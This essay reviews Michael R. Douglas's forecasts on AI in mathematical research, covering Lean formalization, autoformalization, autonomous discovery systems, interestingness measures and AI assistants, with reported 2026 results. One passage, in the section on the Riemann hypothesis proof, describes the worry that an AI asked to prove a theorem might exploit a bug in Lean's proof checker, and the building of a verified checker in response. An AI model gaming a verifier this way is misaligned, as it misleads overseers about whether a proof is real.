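# Michael R. Douglas on how AI will change mathematical research

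## The talk on mathematics in 2030 and its predictions

Michael R. Douglas is a theoretical physicist who since 2019 has been forecasting how computers and artificial intelligence (AI) will change mathematical research. He took his doctorate at Caltech in 1988 under John Schwarz, one of the creators of string theory, which treats elementary particles as vibrations of tiny strings. His best-known work, according to Columbia University's *Michael Douglas* (2020), concerns matrix models, noncommutative geometry and Dirichlet branes. According to Harvard CMSA's *Michael R. Douglas*, he was a professor at Rutgers University, became the first permanent appointee at Stony Brook University's Simons Center for Geometry and Physics in 2008, worked as a researcher at the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies from 2012 to 2020, and is now a senior research scientist at Harvard's Center of Mathematical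 Sciences and Applications.

Douglas's forecasts describe two possible roles for AI. As a research assistant, or "copilot", an AI system helps a mathematician search, compute, write code, conjecture and prove. The more ambitious role is autonomous mathematical discovery, in which a machine chooses its own statements and concepts, proves what it can and builds on the results. Such a machine needs a score for interestingness, meaning how worthwhile a true statement or definition is, because almost all provable statements are trivial. It also needs abstraction, which means defining a named concept, such as "prime" or "group", for a recurring structure so that later statements and proofs are shorter. To think about the pace of progress, Douglas looks to games such as chess, where Elo ratings measure playing strength and the difference between two players' ratings corresponds to a probability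 of winning.

Most of the recent AI systems discussed here are large language models. They learn to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and code, and usually get further training to follow instructions and reason. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful outcomes, such as a won game or a completed proof.

A formal proof is written in a logical language, in enough detail that a computer can check every step. A person or an AI writes the proof, and software called an interactive theorem prover checks it. The most important prover here is Lean, whose main library, Mathlib, contains mathematics that hundreds of volunteers have formalized and reviewed. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a prover's language.

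Douglas presented his early forecasts in a talk he gave at about thirty institutions between 2019 and 2021. In the abstract of one of the first versions, *How will we do mathematics in 2030?* (2019), he said he would show that computer-assisted reasoning would become far more widely used over the coming decade. By mathematics he meant pure and applied mathematics, statistics, much of computer science, and the theoretical and computational parts of physics, chemistry and biology. In the version he gave at CERN, *How will we do mathematics in 2030?* (2021), he explained that he made his predictions by picking lines of research that met a clear need and were already making progress, and then extrapolating.

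Extrapolation of this sort works well for slow, cumulative change but poorly for sudden jumps. Douglas knew this and allowed that a breakthrough in general reasoning might come soon, though he expected its full consequences to take about ten more years.

### Finding a result and trusting it

A mathematician who invents a concept may want to know whether someone else has already defined it, but an ordinary search engine helps only if the concept has a name and the searcher knows it. In his 2020 talk at MIT, *How will we do mathematics in 2030?*, Douglas tried searching by formula instead, using a Brazilian site called SearchOnMath. He first entered something close to the definition of a prime number, a number p that no natural number n greater than 1 divides. The top hit was a question about how to represent a prime number by definition, which impressed him. When he added the missing condition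 that n be smaller than the number itself, without which only 1 qualifies, and replaced p with q, the search failed.

The demonstration changed two things at once, so it isn't a clean experiment, but Douglas had a good reason to blame the letter, because mathematicians habitually write p for a prime and the engine was matching symbols. A German system, MathWebSearch, already addressed this problem with a wildcard variable that matches any letter. Douglas considered this an advance, but not a huge one.

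The deeper problem is that most concepts are defined in terms of other concepts. A simple group, for instance, is a group whose only normal subgroups are the trivial one and the group itself. A searcher could write out the definition of "normal", and then the definitions it depends on, but for research mathematics the query would become very long. The searcher could instead use "normal" as an existing concept, but would then have to know whether the computer's notation is normal(H, G), normal(G, H) or the triangle that group theorists write. Douglas concluded that a good search engine would need a systematic library of shared definitions.

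Douglas's candidate was Formal Abstracts, a project begun by Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions. Authors would state their main theorems in Lean without having to prove them there. Douglas estimated that the project needed a library of about 50,000 definitions, filling 10,000 pages. He based this on group theory, where people had already had to write down the definitions for large verified proofs, and multiplied by the hundred or so subject areas of mathematics. He thought a hundred experts with some help might write the library in a couple of years.

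Nobody has time to rederive everything they find in a search, so Douglas offered three grounds for trusting a result. Curation means using only what a journal or a maintained software library has vetted, which is safe but excludes most of what is available (the main Python repository alone had over 150,000 packages in 2020). Validation means spot-checking, for example by running a subroutine on inputs whose answers are known. Certification, which uses theorem provers, means accepting only results that come with a proof of correctness.

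### One line to state, a hundred to prove

His example was the fundamental theorem of algebra, by which every nonconstant polynomial over the complex numbers has a root. The statement takes about one line in Lean. For a polynomial f of degree greater than 0, the conclusion is written `∃ z : ℂ, f.eval z = 0`, and a reader who has never seen Lean can more or less guess what that means.

The usual proof is short on paper too. Suppose f has no root. Since |f(z)| grows without limit far from the origin, it attains its minimum at some point z₀. Near that point one can write

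f(z) = f(z₀) + (z − z₀)ⁿ g(z), with g(z₀) ≠ 0.

As z moves around a small circle about z₀, the factor (z − z₀)ⁿ takes every possible phase, so somewhere on the circle the second term points in the opposite direction to f(z₀). If the circle is small enough for the variation in g to be negligible, |f(z)| is smaller than |f(z₀)| at that point, which contradicts the choice of z₀.

The Lean version runs to about 100 lines, and Douglas told his MIT audience that he sympathized with anyone who could not match the two versions. Lean users have to name many small propositions that a human author would leave unnamed. They also use "tactics", commands such as "rewrite this expression using that equation", which are procedural and tricky to get right. Douglas considered this work closer to programming than to any traditional mathematical skill.

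Douglas argued that formal verification matters to physicists, though he acknowledged that most of his own papers are not rigorous. His case rested partly on proofs too large for one person to grasp, such as Hales's, which involved solving more than 100,000 optimization problems, and partly on mistakes. For example, between 1996 and 2001 theory and experiment disagreed about the magnetic moment of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, and physicists speculated about new particles. The disagreement came from a theoretical error. People had combined results from several subtheories without matching their conventions. Douglas thought formal verification might have caught the error, but only if the whole calculation had been formalized, and parts of it have no rigorous formulation.

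To make provers easier to use, researchers were training AI to write the proofs. At each step, a prover's user must choose which known facts, or premises, to use, out of hundreds in the immediate context and perhaps millions in the library, and which tactic to apply, out of 40 to 100. Douglas compared this to solitaire. The training resembled the first stage of AlphaGo, the Go program that began by imitating human games. The prover replays proofs that people have written, and researchers record the state of the proof and the human's choice at each step. A neural network then learns to predict the choice from the state.

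In February 2020 Douglas said the network could prove about 50 percent of lemmas it had not seen in training. That was no better than Sledgehammer, an older, hand-built method, though the network had taken much less work. By September 2021 he put the success rate at around 75 percent. These lemmas were short, with proofs of perhaps five to ten lines, and came from the same libraries as the training data, so the speed of improvement is more informative than the success rates themselves, which are weak evidence about performance on research-level theorems.

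Libraries of 30,000 to 70,000 short theorems are small training sets. The preprint server arXiv alone held about 1.5 million papers, which autoformalization would make usable as training data. One obstacle Douglas saw was that translation systems learn from aligned texts, and hardly any mathematics existed in both informal and formal versions. Researchers created aligned texts by translating formal proofs back into prose. The deeper obstacle, he thought, was that mathematical texts are almost never self-contained. A formal translation makes little sense without formal definitions of everything it mentions, including concepts found only in other research papers. So he concluded that autoformalization, like search, depended on the library of definitions.

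### The predictions for 2030

At CERN he doubted that any very clear predictions were possible and then went out on a limb anyway:

- Textbooks will integrate computation in ways that make those of 2021 look dated.
- Computational experiment and numerical methods will go on yielding significant discoveries and proofs, but "of the general character we have seen".
- AI automation will make theorem provers much easier to use. They will be a convenience like computer algebra systems, which some people rely on and many use perhaps once a month, and an introductory course will be a common offering for advanced undergraduates.
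- A large database of formal mathematics will exist. People may organize it, but machines will do the bulk of the formalizing.
- Semantic search, which looks for meaning and not for matching symbols, will be a standard part of literature searches and will have revealed at least one nontrivial connection between different fields.
- Researchers will have largely solved the problem of reusing code from mathematics and physics projects.

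Douglas had grown bolder since the MIT version of the talk, where he expected only "at least partial success" from autoformalization and mentioned code reuse as a subject for another talk. He left open whether computers would prove or invent a major result by themselves.

### Theorem provers and the formal library in 2026

The prediction about ease of use has largely come true, four years early. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify a paper in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who published the piece on his blog in November 2026, remarked that in 2024 he would probably not have believed it. Douglas was also right about the cause, since AI now writes the hundred lines and leaves the mathematician with the one line that was always readable.

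That line still needs care. At a Stanford symposium in spring 2026, covered in The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* (2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura told mathematicians that humans would still have to check whether statements and definitions capture a paper's intent. Buzzard added that the formal libraries were full of gaps, so an AI may have to supply missing definitions itself and may get them wrong. Douglas called this the deeper obstacle in 2021, and it outlasted the shortage of training data.

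The formalization of Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing shows how far autoformalization has progressed and what it still depends on. In 2016 Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one based on a lattice called E₈. That packing fills π⁴/384 of space, or about a quarter. Her proof uses a 2003 theorem of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies that gives an upper bound on packing density for any function meeting certain sign conditions. Viazovska constructed a "magic" function for which this bound equals the density of the E₈ packing.

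In March 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, started a project to put this into Lean. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team wrote the definitions, the theorem statement, much of the supporting theory and a "blueprint", a detailed plan of the argument. In February 2026 Gauss, an autoformalization system from the company Math, Inc., finished the proof in five days. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a clean-up brought it down to 60,000. According to Avigad's *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), the company then used Gauss to verify the 24-dimensional case without further input from the team.

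Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) took this as a milestone. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, they called AI agents "indispensable" to the formal proofs of sphere packing and of the prime number theorem. Avigad was much less enthusiastic. He judged the sphere-packing formalization "close to worthless" on its own, since nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. The people on the project had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use, but Gauss went straight to verifying the result. It repeated local patterns where a human would have factored out a lemma, and reproved facts that Mathlib already contained. Hariharan and colleagues found it easier to generate the proof than to clean it up.

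The list of flagship verified proofs has grown since 2021, when Douglas could name three: the four-color theorem, the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups, and the Kepler conjecture. By October 2026 the list in Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) also included sphere eversion, sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions, a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Buzzard's blog, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that same month, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code.

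Safal Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI's Lean library is the database Douglas predicted. A proof can be shortened by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. In a random sample of 96 of the library's 524 projects, Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 percent of the shortening available this way, compared with 73 percent for Mathlib's. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the gap narrowed to 55 percent against 86. Intermediate claims are supposed to make a proof smaller, but 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs were larger with them than without, compared with 13 percent of Mathlib's. Mathlib is a demanding standard because reviewers polish what goes into it, but Douglas's plans for search and autoformalization called for a polished and shared library.

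So I'd score this prediction as met on volume and half met on purpose.

 

Much as Douglas guessed, machines write most new formal mathematics and people organize the core, but the machine-written part is mostly outside Mathlib. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathize with the aim of formalizing everything but warn against doing it as fast as possible. They think this would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

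Certification has gone further than anything in the talk. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeta function that governs how the primes are distributed. The proof, made with the company's model Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. It has no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts 175,187 modules, roughly twenty times the number of files in Mathlib.

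A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities concluded in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. Four checks supported this conclusion. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was Mathlib's statement rather than a similar-looking one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the export.

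The last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) acknowledges that AI agents had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the resulting worry that an AI told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unasked, but he supervised Claude in building a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is consistent. Douglas's idea of certification now works for a proof too long for anyone to read, but the checker needs a certificate too. Not all of OpenAI's October papers have had such checks. In many cases, according to Xena, nobody had yet run the tests systematically.

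Douglas also forecast that computer-aided discoveries would keep their old character. His model was the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can split the whole numbers from 1 to N into two sets so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c². In 2016 a computer search found a split for N = 7,824 and proved that none exists for 7,825, with a certificate of some 200 terabytes. Searches like that may well continue as he expected, but the Riemann proof shows that his forecast was far too cautious about what computers would contribute to mathematics by 2030.

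### Textbooks, courses, search and code

The remaining predictions are still open. For textbooks, Douglas's inspiration was the classical mechanics text by Gerald Jay Sussman and Jack Wisdom, which works its examples in runnable code from the first chapter. He also wanted automatic grading with partial credit. The University of California, Los Angeles, has an AI-driven grading tool, according to The Stanford Daily, but that is much less than a textbook that makes its rivals look dated. The forecast of a common undergraduate course can be checked against university catalogs in 2030. The course's content may need rethinking, since students whose AI writes the tactics have more use for practice in reading definitions than in writing tactics.

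Current large language models have solved the p-and-q problem in search. They recognize the definition of a prime whatever letter it uses, without the formal library that Douglas thought a good search engine would need. This doesn't show that mathematicians routinely search this way. Douglas's stricter test was for someone to type in a statement from one field and get back a statement from another that nobody had realized was related. A link that an AI system finds by chance while proving a theorem would not clearly count.

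Reusable code is the hardest case to judge. Douglas complained that researchers struggle to build on each other's programs. AI may ease this by making new programs easy to write, which removes the need for reuse without making existing programs easier to build on. The sphere-packing code suggests this is happening, since Gauss often rewrote code it could have reused.

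## How a machine could discover mathematics by itself

In 2021 Douglas left open whether computers would prove or invent anything major on their own by 2030. In March 2025 he said in his Harvard talk *AI in math and theoretical physics* that they still had "discovered no new mathematics by themselves." People had supplied the statement for every meaningful machine proof, and a person using the computer was behind every computer-aided discovery.

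He also meant mathematics that humans already know. Could a computer that knows only what mathematicians knew in about 1800 come up with group theory, or with a construction of the real numbers? Could one that knows only the integers find a correct definition of fractions, and recognize that it had found something? Today's large language models can't be tested this way because their training data already contains the answers. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training a model only on mathematics up to some date, then comparing its discoveries with what people went on to find.

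Producing true statements is the easy part of discovering mathematics. A program can start from the axioms, apply every rule of deduction in every possible way, and eventually list everything provable, but nearly all of the list is junk. Barkeshli and colleagues give a deliberately silly example: a program takes k true statements, joins every pair with "and", and then does the same to the results. The count goes from k to k², k⁴ and k⁸, so ten statements turn into about 10⁶⁴ useless ones after six rounds.

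### Scoring what is interesting

In 2021 Douglas approached this problem through the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by playing against itself, without any human games. A theorem prover that trained the same way would need an equivalent of winning. Proving a theorem can't count as a win, since every step of every deduction proves something. Rewarding only the theorems that people already value may give the machine too little feedback to learn from. So Douglas thought the machine might need its own way to judge what is interesting, and that it could learn this as it would any other scoring function.

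An early program, Douglas Lenat's AM (1976), used hand-written rules of thumb to judge what was interesting. Another option was to score a statement by its similarity to existing mathematics, on the grounds that people try to write down interesting things. Michael Douglas kept a different idea, that a concept is interesting if it aids reasoning. A new statement that simplifies many proofs is interesting for that reason alone. He returned to the subject in April 2024 in a talk at the University of Cambridge on formulas for interestingness and on groups of AI agents that might evolve them.

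The 2026 essay has a formula for this, which Barkeshli and colleagues took from research on programs that write programs. The usefulness of an abstraction A is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten using A),

where P is the existing body of definitions and cost is roughly length. Suppose P is 1,000 symbols long and contains the same 30-symbol pattern ten times. Defining a name for the pattern costs 30 symbols once, and each occurrence then shrinks to, say, 2 symbols. The rewritten P has 720 symbols, so U = 1,000 − 30 − 720 = 250. If the pattern occurred only once, U would be 1,000 − 30 − 972 = −2, and the name wouldn't be worth having.

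The essay has a related measure for theorems, efficiency, which is the length of the shortest proof divided by the length of the shortest statement. A theorem that takes one line to quote and a hundred pages to prove saves a lot of work for everyone who quotes it.

Choosing theorems by efficiency alone would select some that nobody cares about. One example is the claim that no assignment of true and false satisfies a particular long random formula of logic. The claim's shortest proof may be enormous compared with the claim itself, which makes it very efficient. Barkeshli and colleagues place such statements outside human mathematics because their proofs don't compress. Proofs that people care about compress extraordinarily well. The longest proof in Mathlib takes about 600 lines, but Freedman and three coauthors found that it would take about 10¹⁰⁴ if every definition and lemma were unfolded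 into Lean's basic terms.

Compression also has a weakness as a guide to discovery, because U measures only savings on mathematics that already exists. The concept of a group would probably have saved little in 1800, because most of the theorems it shortens came later. Elsewhere in the essay, Barkeshli and colleagues say that a discovered concept should help solve an open problem or open up new directions, so that people use it often afterward. That's a better definition, but a machine can't apply it when it has to decide what to keep. They acknowledge that how to reward a system for creating abstractions is still an open research problem.

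### Where conjectures come from

A machine also needs something to try to prove. The simplest source is an unsound rule of inference, one that can lead from truth to falsehood. An example is guessing the converse of a true statement. This gives a true result for "if two sides of a triangle are equal, then the opposite angles are equal" but a false one for "every multiple of 4 is even". The rule is often wrong, but in the right context its guesses are much more likely to be true than random statements.

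A machine can also generalize from examples. It might collect many finite groups, find a property they all share, and conjecture that every finite group has it. The conjectures are only as good as the collection, so the machine has to keep a varied set of examples and discard redundant ones. Function fitting is a similar method that looks for a simple formula matching given inputs and outputs. For example, the sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which suggests that the first n odd numbers sum to n².

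Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, is an inductive system, meaning it generalizes from examples. It works on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, and on numerical properties of graphs that people coded by hand. It proposes inequalities between these properties and searches a database of graphs for counterexamples. Graffiti doesn't prove its conjectures, but those that survive this check have led to many published papers. Since the user chooses which objects and properties to consider, much of the judgment about what is worth studying still comes from people.

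Deductive systems state conjectures in formal logic, try to prove them, and build on the ones they prove. A recent one, Fermat, alters theorems it has proved, for instance by fixing a variable to a constant or composing two functions. It uses an existing solver, Z3, for the proofs. Fermat can introduce definitions, and it evolves its own interestingness function. However, it is rewarded for reproducing a given set of goals, so people still indirectly influence what counts as interesting.

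Minimo, a deductive system by Poesia and colleagues, learns to make conjectures as well as to prove them. It starts from axioms, such as those of arithmetic, and a small language model that trains only on the system's own output. One cycle goes like this:

1. The language model writes a conjecture. Suppose it is 0 + n = n. The usual definition of addition gives n + 0 = n immediately, but the reversed version needs a proof by induction.
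2. The prover samples many possible sequences of proof steps, favoring those that its past experience makes more probable, and keeps the most promising. If it finds a proof, the probability of that sequence indicates how hard the problem was.
3. The prover trains on the successful proof. It learns from failures too, because an attempt that misses its target has still proved whatever statements it reached along the way.
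4. The conjecture writer trains on the difficulty signal, so that it produces more statements at the edge of what the prover can do. The new theorem joins the corpus, and the cycle starts again.

The loop gives the prover a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty, which is an achievement for a system that starts with no human theorems. But difficulty is a poor measure of interest, since a statement the prover can barely prove may still be pointless. In 2025 Douglas described Minimo's discoveries as simple lemmas in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

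### Why definitions matter more than computing power

Barkeshli and colleagues use a simple model to explain why such systems stall. If a prover has b choices at each step and the proof is D steps long, the search takes time of about

T ≈ b^D.

Good provers do better than this. They consider only a few relevant facts at each step, and they can search forward from the axioms and backward from the goal until the two searches meet, which takes about 2b^(D/2). The growth is still exponential. So the essay replaces b with an effective number of choices and adds a constant α, of order one, to the exponent. Solving for length gives the longest proof a machine can expect to find:

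longest findable proof ≈ log T / (α log b).

With b = 2 and α = 1, a trillion (10¹²) operations are enough to reach proofs of about 40 steps. A thousand times as many reach only about 50 steps. A proof of 100 steps would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 40 billion years at a trillion operations a second.

Suppose the 100-step proof uses the same 15-step argument five times. If the machine first proves that argument as a lemma, which takes about 33,000 operations, each use becomes a single step and the main proof shrinks to 30 steps. Finding the shorter proof then takes about a billion operations.

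The lemma also makes the search harder, because it is one more thing to try at every step. A machine that named every result would therefore be as stuck as one that named none. If this lemma raised b from 2 to 3, a trillion operations would reach only 25 steps, and the 30-step proof would be out of range again.

Finding good abstractions is a search problem too. By the essay's rough estimate, finding one of size c in a corpus of size N takes time N·b^c. With a corpus of a million items, b = 2 and a trillion operations, c can't be much more than 20. Mathematicians get around this limit by nesting small definitions inside each other. Decimal notation, for example, lets us write a million with seven digits, while basic formal arithmetic requires applying the successor function to zero a million times.

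Barkeshli and colleagues call abstraction the main way past the barrier. This is right if b is fixed, but training can also lower b by making the prover better at choosing its next step. At b = 1.1, the prover can reach about 290 steps with the same trillion operations. We can't tell from the model which effect matters more for current AI systems, because nobody has measured b and α for them. But the model gives us strong reason to think that buying more computers is the least effective of the three options.

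### Ten criteria and a table of ratings

The essay ends with ten criteria for an autonomous discoverer. Two are basic: the agent needs an open-ended language for expressing new theorems and concepts, and it must produce proofs that others can verify. Three more concern novelty. The agent should be able to tell whether a theorem is new, meaning it doesn't follow easily from what the agent knows, and it should propose and prove its own theorems and propose its own definitions.

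Four criteria are about judgment. The agent selects a few of its proposals as discoveries and explains why. It can lay out a research program, which takes a sense of what is feasible and the taste to choose worthwhile goals. Independent tests, including human evaluation, should confirm its choices.

The last criterion is the closed-loop test, which Douglas already considered the ultimate one in 2025. To pass, an agent must add its discoveries to its knowledge, start again, and keep finding new and interesting things for as long as it runs. In April 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues knew of no system that had passed. The systems they knew of could run in a loop, but eventually stopped producing anything worthwhile.

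They then had three AI models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro) rate whether each of five systems satisfied, partly satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion. The systems were Minimo, Fermat, Graffiti, Lilo/Stitch (which finds reusable pieces of programs) and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to find better mathematical constructions). No model rated any system as fully able to produce a research program. All three rated Fermat and AlphaEvolve as partly able to do so, and Graffiti as unable.

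The ratings don't support Barkeshli and colleagues' conclusion that Fermat, the newest system, scores highest on all criteria. Minimo scored higher on verifiable proofs and on proposing and proving theorems, while Graffiti and AlphaEvolve scored higher on independent validation. The essay also credits all the systems it surveys with discovering "significant concepts", but according to all three models, Minimo proposes no new definitions.

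Ratings like these are weak evidence about the systems. The essay leaves out the models' explanations, and three models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. The disagreements are more useful, because they show which criteria are vague. For example, the three models' ratings of whether Graffiti can identify a theorem as new were yes, partly and no. People would probably disagree about that too, since Graffiti doesn't prove theorems.

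### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In his 2025 talk, Douglas doubted that a computer would prove the Riemann hypothesis without being able to make discoveries of its own. He thought significant discovery, such as defining a truly novel object or connecting distant fields, probably required deeper understanding than problem solving. Training on problems and answers might not be enough to produce it, though he suspected not much more was needed.

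The first serious attempt came in August 2026, when Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros of the zeta function from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic called this theorem an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Nobody had asked for it, so in one respect it came close to what Douglas meant by autonomous discovery. But the question was already established, and Anthropic presented the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

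Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American judged the problem no closer to a solution than a week earlier, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. An AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, came in October. The full hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, while the weaker one is only that the real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1. The proof of the full hypothesis followed in November.

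Levent Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials over a finite field replace the whole numbers. Stepanov counted solutions by building a function that vanishes many times at each of them, and this "multiplicity" makes the count sharp. Derivatives detect multiplicity, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

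The new proof replaces multiplicity with theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift replaces part of what multiplicity provided. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested chaining together about √X lifts, a number that grows without limit as X does. Alpöge found this astonishing. He knew relatively little about automorphic forms on the larger groups involved, so Claude was the expert in this part of the argument.

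This division of labor comes from Alpöge's own account. He works for Anthropic, but he had little reason to play down his part. A person chose the problem, the analogy and the setting, which make up much of a research program. Claude supplied technical mastery and at least one idea that a specialist wouldn't have expected.

So Douglas was right that a proof would take invention, but wrong if he thought machines would first have to learn to choose their own problems. Inventing a step toward someone else's goal turned out to be a separate ability from deciding what is worth proving, and machines acquired it first. The proof passes one of the essay's two final tests of discovery, solving a famous open problem, though with a person's guidance. It does not address the other, the closed-loop test.

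It is harder to say whether the proof contains new concepts. Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed already, and the only novelty anyone can describe so far is their combination, which fits Douglas's idea of an unexpected connection. The 17 million lines may contain other new ideas. Romero (2026) writes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that we now know the hypothesis is true without knowing the "hows" or "whys". According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had already unpacked the October proof, which set it apart from other recent AI proofs.

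Alpöge expects much shorter versions of the full proof soon. The compression score could help by picking out the definitions in the Lean files that save the most length elsewhere. People could start by reading the definitions with high scores, though a high score wouldn't prove that a definition is a real concept.

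## AI research assistants and the work of human mathematicians

Few mathematicians will ever run an autonomous discovery system, but all of them could use an AI assistant. In March 2025 Douglas guessed that many people in his Harvard audience had dabbled with AI but didn't use it in their regular work. He thought one reason was that a language model is less helpful without tools. A good assistant would use a theorem prover and a symbolic algebra system, and would write and run its own programs.

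Tools help because language models and ordinary software fail in different ways. An algebra system expands a product of a hundred factors correctly every time, while a language model that writes out the expansion may drop a sign. So the model should select the calculation and use the software to run it. A theorem prover can't replace the algebra system. When Douglas later worked in Lean, the long algebraic calculations common in physics were among the hardest things to formalize.

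### How errors limit an assistant

The other reason was reliability. Suppose an assistant gets each step of an argument wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps. The chance that n steps are all correct is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn).

Douglas said that an error rate of ε per step limits an assistant to arguments of about 1/ε steps without help. He meant roughly that an argument of this length has a chance of about 1/e, or 37 percent, of being free of errors. At an error rate of 1 percent, that length is 100 steps, and an argument of 1,000 steps would be free of errors only about once in 23,000 attempts. He considered this a serious limit because mathematics depends on long chains of reasoning.

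This limit is still much less severe than the one on searching for proofs. Halving the error rate doubles the achievable length, while a thousand times the computing power adds only a few steps to a proof search. The formula is also crude, since real mistakes cluster in the hard steps and some are harmless.

Douglas expected error rates to keep falling, and they have. According to the Harvard Gazette's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz* (2025), AI could solve only 30 to 50 percent of the problems from the first three weeks of Michael Brenner's graduate course in applied mathematics in fall 2023, but "everything had changed" by spring 2025.

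He also expected assistants to get better at catching their own mistakes, which has the same effect. If a review catches nine errors in ten and the assistant redoes those steps, an error rate of 1 percent falls to about 0.1 percent, and the limit rises from 100 steps to 1,000. A second review could raise the limit to 10,000, but only if it catches mistakes the first one missed, and a model that rereads its own work may overlook an error for the same reason it made the error.

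A theorem prover catches every invalid step, so an AI assistant's mistakes slow the work but don't make the proof wrong. Even an assistant that failed nine times out of ten would need only about ten attempts per step, or about 100,000 attempts for a proof of 10,000 steps. This assumes that the assistant has chosen an approach that can work, because the prover can't detect when a valid step doesn't help prove the theorem.

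The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much longer a reliable proof can be when a computer checks it. Anthropic released a complete Lean version in September 2026, building partly on Kevin Buzzard's project, according to Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*. Claude wrote about fourteen million lines in eleven days, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). If each line counts as a step, Claude would need an error rate of about one in twenty million to have an even chance of getting every line right without a checker.

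Even if AI reasoning does become that reliable, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, expect formal proof to be worth the trouble for large theories that others build on. They compare formal proofs to compiled programs. A compiler checks and translates a program once, in advance, which is worthwhile for large programs that people use for years.

Most everyday uses of an assistant have no such checker, so a person has to check the results. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks its output independently, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Hugo Duminil-Copin, an earlier medalist, said in December 2025 that he found AI useful mainly for writing and transcription.

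### What formal logic leaves out

A good part of any mathematics paper has no clear translation into formal logic. Douglas listed four kinds of material that an assistant would need to handle anyway:

- workflows, meaning sequences of computations or proofs that serve a larger goal
- motivations for definitions and for the intermediate steps of a proof
- estimates of which problems are easy and which are hard
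- intuitive connections between problems or fields

Douglas's example of a workflow is simulating a differential equation accurately from given starting conditions. Even with good library software, someone has to choose among many methods and decide how to test the result.

Douglas describes a "dynamicist's workbench," an idea he credits to Gerald Jay Sussman in 1987. The user supplies a differential equation, and the system designs and runs numerical experiments to help work out how the solutions behave. For a motor-driven pendulum, the system might try a range of starting positions and find that some lead to a regular swing and others to motion that never repeats. It would then rerun the irregular cases with smaller time steps, in case rounding errors caused the irregularity.

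Douglas said earlier attempts at such systems stalled because special-purpose programs were expensive to write and it was hard to compute with facts from many sources. The older plan was to invent a formal language for describing how a system behaves. He hoped language models would remove the need to formalize everything. A researcher studying the Solar System could give the assistant a bibliography, and it would find the relevant results, data and software and run the standard analyses.

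This flexibility has a drawback that Douglas didn't spell out. A theorem prover can't check whether the assistant has misread a paper or mixed up two units, so the 1/ε limit fully applies to this kind of work. Numerical experiments at least allow partial checks, such as halving the time step and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Conjectures from data

Machine learning can also help people find statements to prove. In work with Kyu-Hwan Lee, Douglas defined a mathematical dataset as a set of objects, such as knots, graphs or elliptic curves, together with a function that assigns numbers to each object and a way of picking finite samples. The learning algorithm usually has no built-in mathematical knowledge and only searches for patterns in the numbers.

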